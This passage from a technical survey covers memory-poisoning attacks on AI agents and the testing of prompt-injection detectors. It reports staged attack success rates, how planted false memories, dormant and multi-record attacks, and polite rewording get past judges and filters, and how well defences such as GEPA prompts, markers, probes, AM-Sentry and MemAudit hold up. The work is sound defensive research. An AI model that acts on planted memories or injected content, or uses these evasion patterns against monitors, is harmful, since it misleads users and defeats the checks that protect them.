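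P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved)

When an assistant writes a memory, a detector can compare the proposed memory with the document and the user's own words. When the assistant retrieves the memory, the detector often has only the memory and the user's new request. When the assistant uses the memory, the detector can check the planned action.

How an agent loads its memories makes a large difference to how often poisoned memories affect it. Of two open-source agents, Hermes copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw looks up memories only when it calls a search tool. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, attacked both agents, both running gpt-oss-120b. Hermes saved the attacker's content in 67% of cases on average, and the saved content affected 65% of follow-up sessions.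 The figures for OpenClaw were 34% and 17%. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw. Hermes also saves memories more readily, which helps it on long tasks.

An overall rate can hide where a defence works. *Hidden in Memory*, the May 2026 study of delayed memory attacks, measured the stages separately. These are its results for two models when the false memory concerned the assistant's conversation and the later request was on a related subject:

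| Model | Written | Retrieved | Used | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 94% | 42% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% | 40% |

The products are almost equal, but GPT-5.4 saves nearly every false memory and ignores more than half of those it retrieves, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saves fewer and acts on most of those it retrieves. If a team kept GPT-5.4's stored memories and switched to DeepSeek V4-Pro, which used 85% of the false memories it retrieved, the product would double to about 79%. A team that tracked only the overall rate would not be able to predict this increase.

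The product is approximate because the researchers measured writing on one sample of attacks and the later stages on another. For the six models they tested, the products range from 39% to 78%. The researchers' own end-to-end rates, which couple the stages, range from 41% to 74%.

### The sleeper-memory study

The researchers made 700 test cases by pairing false memories with documents from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 cases, the false memory concerned preferences, beliefs or the assistant's manner, and in the other 200 it was meant to change how an agent uses its tools. An automated search found an attack that worked across many documents and goals.

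Some assistants save memories by calling a tool themselves. In others, a separate program called a memory manager reads the conversation and decides what to keep. The study tested both designs:

| Model | Conversation, own tool | Conversation, manager | Actions, own tool | Actions, manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
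| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

The manager saved fewer false memories for every model. However, a manager can run in the background after the conversation, when a check on incoming documents can no longer stop the text.

Test results also depend on which attack is used. An older attack, which hides the false memory in an invented user review, succeeded against the two GPT models in fewer than 5% of cases. A team that tested only with this attack would have judged both models nearly immune.

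Retrieval depended mostly on the subject of the later request. The application retrieved the false memory for 90% to 98% of related requests and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. For related requests, models used 42% to 85% of the retrieved memories about conversation and 60% to 89% of those about actions. For unrelated requests, they used at most 17%. A false memory can therefore have no effect for months while the user asks about other things, and a test with random requests would miss most of the danger. Even when a model acts on the memory, it can appear to do what the user asked.

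Commercial manipulation was among the easiest goals to achieve. Companies and others already have a motive for it. In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender security team reported attempts to plant recommendations in assistants' memories (*Manipulating AI memory for profit*). Dash and colleagues cite this report as real-world evidence of memory poisoning.

The researchers also repeated some of their successful laboratory attacks by hand on public web interfaces. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 22 of 25. This is evidence that the results carry over to real products, but the rates overstate how often a new attack would succeed, because the researchers repeated only attacks that had already worked.

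### Telling the assistant what not to save

The simplest defence is to tell the model in the system prompt not to follow instructions in outside content to save memories. This stopped every attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro still saved 87% to 97% of the false memories about conversation.

Two stronger versions did better. One used GEPA, a method that rewrites a prompt repeatedly in response to its failures. The other combined the simple instruction with markers around all outside text. The researchers tested each against the original attack and against an adaptive attack, for which the search had access to the defended prompt. These are the write rates for false memories about conversation, when models used their own memory tool:

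| Model | No defence | GEPA, original attack | GEPA, adaptive attack | Markers, original attack | Markers, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 16.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% | 64.6% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
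| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 0.4% | 25.2% | 68.2% | 56.4% |

With GEPA, Kimi K2.6 still saves almost two-thirds of the false memories when the attack adapts, although GEPA seems to be a near-complete solution when it doesn't. Markers hold up well for Kimi K2.6 but fail for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A team therefore has to repeat these tests on its own model, and again when it changes models.

The adaptive attack sometimes did worse than the original, as with markers on DeepSeek V4-Pro. This suggests that the adaptive search was not very strong. A real attacker could use the original instead, so the higher figure in each pair is the one to plan for. The zeros for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are good evidence of resistance to these two attacks, but weaker evidence of resistance to a patient attacker.

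With either the simple instruction or the GEPA version, all the models still saved memories when a user directly asked them to. That test does not show whether they stopped saving useful facts from documents, which is the loss these instructions are most likely to cause.

### Probes and document scanners

The researchers also trained probes to tell clean documents from documents containing the attack. The best single-layer probes had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99, and 125 training documents were enough to exceed 0.95. A probe could get such scores just by recognising the attack's wording, as Kale and Vishwanath's probes did by recognising formatting. Testing the probes on harmless documents with similar wording, such as a user's own notes on what the assistant should remember, could help check for this.

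Probes trained on one model did no better than chance on another (0.48 to 0.54) with a simple method of matching the two models' activations. Rotating one set of activations to fit the other raised the scores to between 0.74 and 0.85, compared with 0.77 to 0.88 for probes trained on the second model itself.

A document scanner is a language model that reads each document before the assistant does and tries to remove any planted passage. The best one, which used Gemma-4-26B, had a "localization score" above 0.96, which presumably measures how well the text the scanner selects matches the planted passage. The main results don't include a false-alarm rate, so a scanner that finds every planted passage could still delete a harmless sentence from many clean documents.

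### Ordinary injection detectors

Many teams already have an injection detector and may hope it also covers memory attacks. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors on a benchmark with 3,240 attacks. They separated attacks with recognisable signs, such as a command to remember something, from attacks that only present a plausible false fact or an invented record of past success. DataFilter and CommandSans are trained models that remove injected instructions from text.

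| Detector | Harmless items flagged | All attacks caught | Recognisable attacks caught | Plausible attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.3% | 38% | 52% | 18% |
| DataFilter | 53% | 23% | 29% | 11% |
| CommandSans | 45% | 52% | 68% | 28% |
| PromptArmor | 1.0% | 68% | 84% | 43% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 5.3% | 48% | 48% | 47% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 8.7% | 61% | 73% | 43% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 2.7% | 62% | 74% | 42% |

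PromptArmor, the LLM judge, was the best of the four without changes, but it missed more than half of the plausible attacks. DataFilter flagged harmless items more than twice as often as attacks.

After retraining, CommandSans caught more attacks and its false-positive rate fell from 45% to 8.7%, so Dash and colleagues are too harsh on it when they say that retraining brought no meaningful improvement. PIGuard's result is harder to judge. It caught many more plausible attacks after retraining, but it also flagged sixteen times as many harmless items, and lowering the original model's threshold might have produced some of the same gain.

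The false-positive rates are all multiples of a third of a percent, so they probably come from 300 harmless items, although the benchmark contains 2,997. PIGuard's 0.3% would then be one false alarm, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, found that polite wording got most attacks past a judge that caught most direct orders. They sent false information by email and calendar invitation to five memory agents, each running on four models. The agents saved it about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60%. Each of the 16 scenarios had one version written as orders and another written as a polite request or statement of a false fact. PromptArmor, running on GPT-5.4-mini, detected 85% of the orders and 6% of the polite versions. DataFilter detected no attacks of either kind.

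Most of these agents almost never followed an ordinary injection taken from AgentDojo, so resisting familiar injections does little to protect a model's memory. PromptArmor did much better on AgentDojo's attacks than on these memory attacks, probably because it has the judge look for injected instructions, and a false claim that a colleague's address has changed contains none.

### Rules for saving and retrieving

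Torres and colleagues built AM-Sentry, which asks a judge about the memory itself. It has three saving policies of increasing strictness and an optional screen at retrieval. The mildest policy only asks whether the memory will be useful. In the middle policy, the judge gives the memory four scores between 0 and 1: how useful it is (u), how reliable the information is (r), how trustworthy its origin is (o), and how much its type could affect behaviour (t). Ordinary code then computes:

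usefulness = 0.6u + 0.4r

risk = t × (1 − o)

The policy saves the memory if usefulness is above 0.4 and risk is below 0.6. Instructions have a type score of 1.0, workflows 0.7, preferences 0.5, contact details 0.1 and facts 0. An instruction from an untrusted sender, whose origin score is 0.2, has a risk of 0.8, so the policy rejects it.

But a false bank account number counts as a fact, so its risk is zero no matter who sent it. If the judge rates it essential (u = 1), its usefulness is 0.6 even if the judge also rates it completely unreliable (r = 0), and the policy saves it. Preferences and contact details can't reach the risk limit either. In the tests, this policy let through 70% to 84% of the polite attacks with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, and at least 71% with GPT-5.4-mini.

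Under the strictest policy, a judge applies a seven-item checklist. It rejects any memory that it judges could harmfully change the agent's behaviour, and it checks the memory's source and whether it contradicts other memories. A second judge then looks for signs that the text influenced the first judge. This policy let through an average of 15% of the polite attacks with three of the models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, an older and smaller model.

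The retrieval screen drops memories that are irrelevant to the request, contain orders, contradict trusted information or make unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. Together with the strictest saving policy, it cut the overall attack success rate to below 12% on average for the three better models and to 20% for Llama. Llama's saving policy had stopped so little that most of its protection came from the retrieval screen, after the false memory had been stored.

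Torres and colleagues measured how much usefulness the agents lost, using questions and tasks from a simulated working week that included changed deadlines and contact details. With the strictest policy or the screen on, the overlap between the A-Mem agent's answers and the reference answers fell by 0.01 to 0.04 with most models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents made the right tool calls about as often as before. The loss is small, but the attackers in these tests didn't adapt to AM-Sentry, and Torres and colleagues chose the weights in its formulas by intuition.

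A memory filter that depends on a model's confidence can fail completely. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, gave every proposed memory a trust score based partly on a model's own assessment. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 proposed memories, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it saved 82 of 151, and 54 of those were poisoned. All 82 had a trust score of 1.0, so no threshold could have separated the poisoned memories from the rest.

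### Harm spread over several memories or delayed

A check made when a memory is saved examines one memory at a time, but the harm may depend on several memories or on a later situation. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,227 cases on ten models. In *single-record* attacks, one memory contains the whole falsehood, such as a false server address. In *multi-record* attacks, several memories each look plausible and mislead the agent only in combination. In *dormant* attacks, a memory has no effect until a particular task comes up, such as preparing a monthly report.

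The table shows the share of attacked cases in which the agent gave the attacker's answer. The last column shows the share of correct answers with no attack.

| Defence | Single-record | Multi-record | Dormant | All attacks | Correct with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% | 63% | 94.4% |
| Consistency check at writing | 5% | 23% | 28% | 20% | 93.7% |
| LLM judge at writing | 12% | 22% | 19% | 18% | 93.8% |
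| Prompt Guard | 13% | 30% | 35% | 28% | 93.3% |
| Source reliability at retrieval | 44% | 17% | 72% | 52% | 94.0% |
| Combined defence | 4% | 12% | 14% | 11% | 93.8% |

The consistency check, which tests whether a new memory is plausible and fits the existing ones, was the best individual defence against single-record attacks. Favouring memories from reliable sources at retrieval hardly helped against these, but it cut multi-record attacks from 52% to 17%. Multi-record attacks work only if all their pieces are in the context at once, so moving one piece down the ranking can stop them. On average across the defences that act when memories are written, 39% of multi-record attacks got into memory but failed because the application didn't retrieve every piece. When it retrieved every piece, 84% of the attacks changed the answer.

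Gao and colleagues conclude that checks made when a record is written to memory have a structural blind spot for multi-record and dormant attacks. Their figures support this for multi-record attacks but not for dormant ones, where the judge removed about three-quarters of the corruption, the same proportion as for single-record attacks. A dormant instruction, such as a standing rule to send reports to an outsider, can look suspicious before anything triggers it.

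These are rates of wrong answers, so they don't show how many poisoned memories each check caught or how many genuine ones it rejected. The share of correct answers with no attack, a rough guide to false alarms, fell by about one point or less for every defence in the table, but a standard perplexity filter brought it down to 61%, presumably by rejecting memories that the answers needed.

Another way to catch a memory that looks harmless alone is to compare it with others at retrieval. A-MemGuard, a defence from 2025, validates memories by consensus. If the agent retrieves several records of similar past tasks, most of them should lead to similar reasoning, and a record that leads to different reasoning is suspicious. A-MemGuard also keeps a second memory. Torres and colleagues point out that this comparison doesn't work for a store of separate facts, because a fact such as a contact's address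 doesn't lead to a line of reasoning. Sunil and colleagues add that A-MemGuard needs direct access to the memory system, which a customer of a hosted assistant may not have. The consensus is also unreliable if most of the retrieved memories are poisoned.

### MINJA in an empty and a filled memory

MINJA, an attack Dong and colleagues published in 2025, targets assistants that share one memory among many users. The attacker is an ordinary user who gets the assistant to store false records through normal conversation. Dong and colleagues reported that over 95% of injections succeeded and that attacks then succeeded over 70% of the time on most data sets.

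Sunil and colleagues retested it in January 2026 on an assistant for health records, where a successful attack makes the assistant return another patient's data. They argued that the original tests started with too little genuine memory. In their own tests, they added six genuine memories, two of them about the targeted patient:

| Memory before the attack | Memories retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
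|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six genuine memories | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six genuine memories | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six genuine memories | 10 | 38% | 27% |

When the assistant retrieved three memories, the genuine ones about the patient resembled the question more closely and tended to displace the false ones. Llama 3.1 8B still accepted almost every injection, but it followed the correct examples around the false ones. Retrieving more memories brought the false ones back. In the last two rows, the attacker also made four attempts instead of two, so ten retrieved memories could include all six genuine and all four false ones.

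Sunil and colleagues infer that attacks on a real hospital system, with its millions of records, would rarely succeed. That is plausible for patients whom staff often ask about, but a patient with no earlier questions in memory would have little of this protection, however many records the system holds about others. The test also used only one pair of patients, with 50 wordings of the attack, and an assistant that ranks memories by how many letters differ from the question. Most current systems compare meanings instead, and an attacker can word a false memory to suit that method. In the sleeper-memory study, false memories stored alongside genuine ones still reached the context for at least 90% of related requests.

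### Auditing after harm

If a false memory gets past every check, someone may eventually notice a harmful answer. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, describe a way to find the memories responsible. It starts from a set of harmful events, each with the request, the answer and the memories that the agent retrieved:

1. For each event, it removes one retrieved memory at a time and runs the request again. The memory's *influence* is the amount by which the harm falls.
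2. It adds up each memory's influence over all events.
3. It compares memories across the whole store. A memory's *anomaly score* is high if it contradicts others on the same subject.
4. It scales both scores, combines them and deletes the memories with the highest totals.

In symbols, with m for a memory and N(m) for the memories most similar to it:

influence(m) = harm with m − harm without m

anomaly(m) = Σ contradiction(m, n) × similarity(m, n), summed over n in N(m)

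total(m) = 0.6 × influence(m) + 0.4 × anomaly(m)

A memory with a scaled influence of 0.8 and a scaled anomaly score of 0.5 has a total of 0.68. The first step applies the leave-one-out test from the section on documents' effects to memories. The test has the same weakness here when several false memories support each other. The anomaly score is meant to catch some of those cases.

Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit on MINJA in two settings. With 20% of memories poisoned, attack success on multiple-choice questions fell from 70% to 0% for GPT-4o and from 50% to 0% for GPT-4o-mini. For DeepSeek, it fell from 70% to 10% in one of the paper's tables and to 0% in another. In a simulated shop with 15% of memories poisoned, attack success fell from at least 80% to 0% for all three models. Deleting the same number of memories at random made almost no difference. On the multiple-choice questions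 with GPT-4o, 32% of attacks still worked when MemAudit used only influence, and 46% when it used only the anomaly score.

The method stops working abruptly as poisoning increases. With 25% of memories poisoned, attacks on the questions still succeeded 40% to 70% of the time after the audit. In the shop, they succeeded at least 80% of the time once 24% of memories were poisoned. With that many false memories, the anomaly score no longer helps, because they agree with each other and don't look unusual. The audit's success probably depends on the share of poisoned memories among those on the same subject. If an assistant has only three notes about a supplier, two false ones could defeat the audit even in a store of thousands.

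The zeros also depend on favourable conditions. The tests measured harm by checking for the attacker's own target, such as the purchase of one particular product, which an investigator would often not know in advance. After the deletion, Tan and colleagues repeated the same tasks they had used to find the harmful events. They also appear to have chosen the weight of 0.6 using those tasks, and with a weight of 0.4 or 0.8, 19% to 40% of attacks still worked. They don't report how many genuine memories the audit deleted.

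An audit requires the application to log which memories it retrieved for each answer, or at least to be able to repeat the retrieval. When poisoning is too dense for targeted deletion, Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier copy of the memory, although this also deletes every genuine memory saved after that copy was made. Dash and colleagues recommend recording the source of each memory when the agent saves it. An investigator who has confirmed one false memory could then find and check every other memory from the same document or sender, including those that haven't yet affected an answer.

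## Testing a detector before relying on it

Published results for Meta's first Prompt Guard vary so much between tests that a single score is a poor guide to how a detector will perform in a new application. Much of the variation comes from differences in what the tests contain.

### What the benchmarks contain

Many published detection rates come from benchmarks that researchers built for another purpose, which was to measure how often language models obey injected instructions.

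*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the source of many figures in earlier sections, pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same simulated setting. The simulated office, for example, has 40 user tasks and 6 attacker goals, which make 240 of the 629 test cases. After each run, a program checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. The scoring uses no language model, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a model acting as judge.

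AgentDojo measures how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes under attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. It is designed to let others add new attacks, since a defence can easily stop any fixed one. Small details of wording greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. One attack succeeded 45.8% of the time against GPT-4o, but only 23.7% of the time when it addressed the model as Claude. A team that reuses AgentDojo's attacks on another model therefore has to change the model name in them.

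*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduces BIPIA, a benchmark without an agent. A model reads one piece of content and does one of five tasks with it: answering questions about an email, a web page or a table, summarising a news article, or fixing code. The content has one of 250 attacker instructions at its start, middle or end. Half the types of attack are for training defences and half for testing them. The test portion has 86,250 prompts, but they combine only 400 pieces of content with 125 instructions, so far fewer of the items are independent. GPT-4 followed 31% of the attacks, the highest rate of the 25 models tested, so most attacks failed on every model. A detection rate on BIPIA counts catching these the same as catching attacks that would have worked.

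InjecAgent, from 2024, gives a model a single tool output that already contains an attack, so the model doesn't have to plan or choose which tools to call, unlike in AgentDojo. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, counts 1,054 InjecAgent cases, all of them attacks, so measuring a detector's false-positive rate requires other data.

τ-bench contains no attacks at all. It simulates customer-service agents for a retailer and an airline, and a tester who wants to use it for detectors has to add the attacks.

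Newer benchmarks fill some of the gaps. *StepGuard* (2026) uses AgentDyn, which has longer tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. AgentDyn also includes helpful instructions from third parties, so a detector that flags every instruction would do badly.

### Replaying known-good tool calls

In October 2026, Liu adapted AgentDojo, τ-bench and BIPIA to test fifteen detectors and two LLM judges. The hard part was getting tool outputs that were certain to be harmless and in exactly the form an agent would receive.

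AgentDojo lists the tool calls that solve each user task. Liu ran these calls without an attack or a language model and saved what the tools returned, which gave 339 harmless outputs from the 97 tasks. He then planted an attack at every point where an outsider could write, such as the description of a calendar event, and ran the same calls again. He labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean run.

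He had first labelled the outputs by searching each one for the attack's text. But AgentDojo breaks long text into new lines when it formats an output, so the search missed every copy of one common attack, and he mislabelled those outputs as harmless. Any detector that caught them would have appeared to raise false alarms. Comparing outputs with the clean run avoids this problem.

The same method gave 1,533 harmless outputs from τ-bench's 675 tasks. To create the attacks, Liu added InjecAgent's 62 instructions to product names, which a marketplace seller could write, and got 584 injected outputs. He used three of BIPIA's five tasks and only the attacks in the test half.

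A replay takes little compute and is repeatable, but it follows the shortest known route through a task. A real agent may search twice or open the wrong file, and each extra output it reads is another chance for a false alarm.

### Results for fifteen detectors

The table shows nine of the fifteen detectors and both judges. The columns for harmless outputs and tasks use each detector's default threshold. The columns for attacks caught use a threshold that flags 1% of the harmless outputs in the same test.

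| Detector | AgentDojo: harmless outputs flagged | AgentDojo: harmless tasks stopped | AgentDojo: attacks caught | τ-bench: harmless outputs flagged | τ-bench: attacks caught | BIPIA: attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 66.9% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 9.5% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 11.0% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
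| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 0.0% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 4.4% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 46.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 0.0% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 0.7% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Judge, Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | 57.4% | 4.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
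| Judge, Llama 3.1 8B | – | – | 55.3% | 5.4% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

A team that chose a detector by its results on the BIPIA benchmark would pick PIGuard, which caught 95.1% of the attacks. At the same false-positive rate on AgentDojo, PIGuard caught 2.1%. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, caught only 37.7% on BIPIA.

Horizon-Labs caught all 584 injected outputs in τ-bench, but these contained only 62 different instructions. By the rule of three, it could still miss up to about 5% of new instructions of the same kind.

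The AgentDojo detection rates are less precise than they look. The comparison has 585 harmless outputs and 432 injected ones across three styles of attack, or 195 and 144 per style. These add up to the original 339, so the 585 are almost certainly the same 195 outputs counted three times. One per cent of 195 is about two, so one or two unusual outputs determine the threshold. The Llama judge's detection rate of 55.3% has a 95% interval of 26.6% to 75.2%, and Liu attributes this width to a few harmless outputs with high scores.

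Those 195 outputs, which come from calls whose results an outsider couldn't alter, are also the easier ones. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 20.0% of them and 29.5% of all 339, so it flagged about 42% of the other 144, which are clean versions of the outputs that later carried attacks. A threshold that flags 1% of the easier outputs could flag a much larger share of these clean versions.

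### Rankings on different benchmarks

Liu used Kendall's rank correlation to check whether a detector's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another. The correlation is 1 if every pair of detectors is in the same order on both benchmarks, −1 if every pair is in the opposite order, and 0 if the two cases are equally common.

| Benchmarks compared | Ranked by | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA and AgentDojo | Attacks caught at 1% FPR | 0.01 |
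| AgentDojo and τ-bench | Attacks caught at 1% FPR | 0.28 |
| BIPIA and τ-bench | Attacks caught at 1% FPR | 0.31 |
| AgentDojo and τ-bench | Harmless outputs flagged | 0.67 |

A correlation of 0.01 means that, of the 105 possible pairs of the fifteen detectors, BIPIA and AgentDojo rank 53 in the same order and 52 in opposite orders. Even the two agent benchmarks gave very different results for some detectors. Prismor caught 72.2% of attacks on one and 15.2% on the other, while Sheltron caught 20.1% and 95.2%, respectively. None of the three detection correlations is statistically distinguishable from zero, but fifteen detectors are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

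False-alarm rates were much more consistent than detection rates. A detector that flagged many harmless outputs in AgentDojo usually flagged many in τ-bench too, although the two benchmarks have different authors, tools and formats. False-alarm rates on ordinary prose did not predict those on tool outputs. ProtectAI's second detector flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% and 66.9% of the harmless tool outputs in the two benchmarks. A team can therefore use published false-alarm rates on tool outputs to rule out some detectors, but it still has to measure detection rates itself.

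### Overlap with training data

A detector may do well on a benchmark because its developers trained it on similar material. Liu searched the published training data of PIGuard and Horizon-Labs for exact copies of benchmark text.

PIGuard's training data includes 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half, along with 31% of its clean emails and 22% of its clean code samples. It includes none of the attacks in the test half, so PIGuard's developers respected the split. But both halves come from the same source and place attacks in the same kinds of content. PIGuard detected 97.9% of attacks when Liu included those from the training half and 95.1% when Liu left them out, so excluding them made the test only slightly harder.

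Training on an attack helped PIGuard much less when the attack appeared in a different context. Its training data includes 53 of InjecAgent's 62 instructions, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. In τ-bench, it caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing those 53 instructions and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. Because the second group has so few instructions, the comparison could miss a modest benefit from training, but not a large one.

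Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs that resemble their training inputs in form. The Horizon-Labs detector fits this conclusion, since it was trained on agent-style inputs but on none of the benchmarks' attacks. This evidence is indirect, because the detectors also differ in size, age and design. But Jia and colleagues' result also supports the conclusion, since their retrained DeBERTa classifier missed far fewer planted instructions than Prompt Guard 2.

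The search found only exact copies, so it could have missed paraphrases. Most developers also don't publish their training data. Wolf Defender's documentation reports an evaluation on attacks derived from AgentDojo, which makes its 73.8% there harder to interpret. HiddenLayer, which sells its own detection products, warns that public attack collections become outdated as developers train on them, and that many come from hacking contests with one narrow goal, such as making a model print a set phrase.

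### Attack goals that detectors missed

Every attacker goal in AgentDojo is an action, such as sending money. BIPIA also has attacks that change how the model answers the user's question, for example by encoding the reply, and attacks that make it do an unrelated, harmless task. BIPIA's code attacks either gather information or change the system.

Liu compared how well detectors caught attacks with different goals, setting each detector's threshold to flag 1% of BIPIA's harmless items. PIGuard caught 93% of the attacks that set an unrelated task. The first Prompt Guard caught 39%, and no other detector or judge caught more than 20%. Sheltron caught 87% of the attacks that change the answer but only 16% of the code attacks that alter the system. The Qwen judge caught 61% of those code attacks but only 1% of the attacks that change the answer.

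The judge's result is partly due to Liu's question, which covered only actions and tasks that the user hadn't requested. Fomin tried four versions of a judge's prompt, and detection of indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%. The version that detected 93% also flagged 18.9% of all harmless items and 91.1% of BIPIA's clean emails, so its higher detection rate was not an improvement.

The harm from a missed attack depends on the attacker's goal and the application. Getting an email assistant to perform an unrelated task is a nuisance, but in an application that recommends products, changing the answer can be all the attacker wants. A detector's average result over all attack goals therefore can't guide the team building either application.

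### Formatting

A detector can score the same content differently when its format changes. In a test on software README files, removing the markup cut PIGuard's false-alarm rate from 24.6% to 5.6%. AgentDojo's outputs are records in which each value has a field name. When Liu removed the field names, the share of harmless outputs that PIGuard flagged fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it still caught about as many attacks.

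Removing field names is an easy improvement at the default threshold, but with the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's attacks without them. For Sheltron, labelling the text as a tool result cut the false-positive rate on AgentDojo from 28.6% to 10.6%, but detection at a 1% false-positive rate also fell, from 30.3% to 20.1%. A team should test each format at the threshold it plans to use, and test again if a tool's output format changes.

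### Limits of the fifteen-detector study

AgentDojo and τ-bench both return tidy synthetic records, while real tools return long web pages and messy documents. Format alone changed false-alarm rates several-fold, so the exact percentages will not carry over to real tools. Liu also chose where to plant the attacks in τ-bench, and other detectors might have done better if he had planted them in reviews or seller messages. He set each threshold on the same harmless outputs he used for testing, which makes every detector look somewhat better than it would in use.

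All the attacks were fixed, so the detection rates are upper limits for an attacker who knows which detector is in place. The study covers no commercial detection services. It is a preprint by a single author, who used Claude to write the code, run the experiments and draft the paper under his direction. The code is public, and a team should rerun the comparison before rejecting or buying a detector based on these numbers.

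### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Developers usually test a detector on items held back at random from the datasets they trained it on. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, held back whole datasets instead. He collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious, and merged two datasets that were nearly the same. The malicious texts include jailbreaks and harmful requests as well as injections. He trained linear probes on all but one dataset, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this until every dataset had been left out once.

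| Model whose activations the probe reads | AUROC, random split | AUROC, whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The drop is 8 to 17 points. For Llama, the probe put about one pair in eleven in the wrong order, compared with one in 250 on the random split.

Results for single datasets are more useful than the average to someone running a detector. The Enron emails, a public archive of business mail, are all harmless in this collection. The Llama probe flagged 0.8% of them when it had trained on other Enron emails and 17.4% when it had trained on none. Accuracy on another dataset fell from 94.5% to 69.1%, while accuracy on a third fell by only 1.2 points. The detection rate for InjecAgent's attacks was 98.9% with Llama and zero with the smallest Qwen model. Because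 the results vary this much, a team can't assume the average drop will apply to its own traffic.

The gap in accuracy arises partly because eleven of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a probe can classify their text correctly by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the model's activations 96.6% of the time. In five datasets that contain both attacks and harmless text, the gap still averaged 12.5 points. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and the best improved accuracy by 0.7 points.

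This ICLR 2026 workshop paper tested probes that Fomin trained himself. Leaving out a dataset requires retraining, so a team can't run this test on someone else's finished detector. The team can run it on its own probe or text filter, leaving out one tool or application each time. The held-out data must differ from the training data. Leaving out one of two datasets from the same generator proves little, as was the case with the two halves of BIPIA for PIGuard.

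### Adaptive testing

A held-out dataset tests a detector on unfamiliar text, but not on text written to evade that detector. Fomin reports that in 2025 Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past twelve recent defences, and argued that tests with fixed attacks overstate how robust defences are.

An adaptive test needs rules, and its result means little without them.

*Knowledge* covers what the testers have access to, which may be only the use of the application, the detector's scores, or a full copy of the detector. If the detector is free to download, as Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard are, a team should assume that attackers can practise on a copy. Testers can reasonably do without some information, such as the secret string in DataSentinel.

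*Attempts* covers how many times an attacker may try and what they learn from each failure. The budgets in earlier sections differ a lot: 50 search steps per attack against AlignSentinel, 129 agent runs for the split instructions, and 100 attempts per environment in Anthropic's browser test. An attack that fails after 50 steps may work after 5,000. If the adaptive attack does worse than the fixed one, as it did for some prompts that protect an assistant's memory, the search was probably too weak to be informative.

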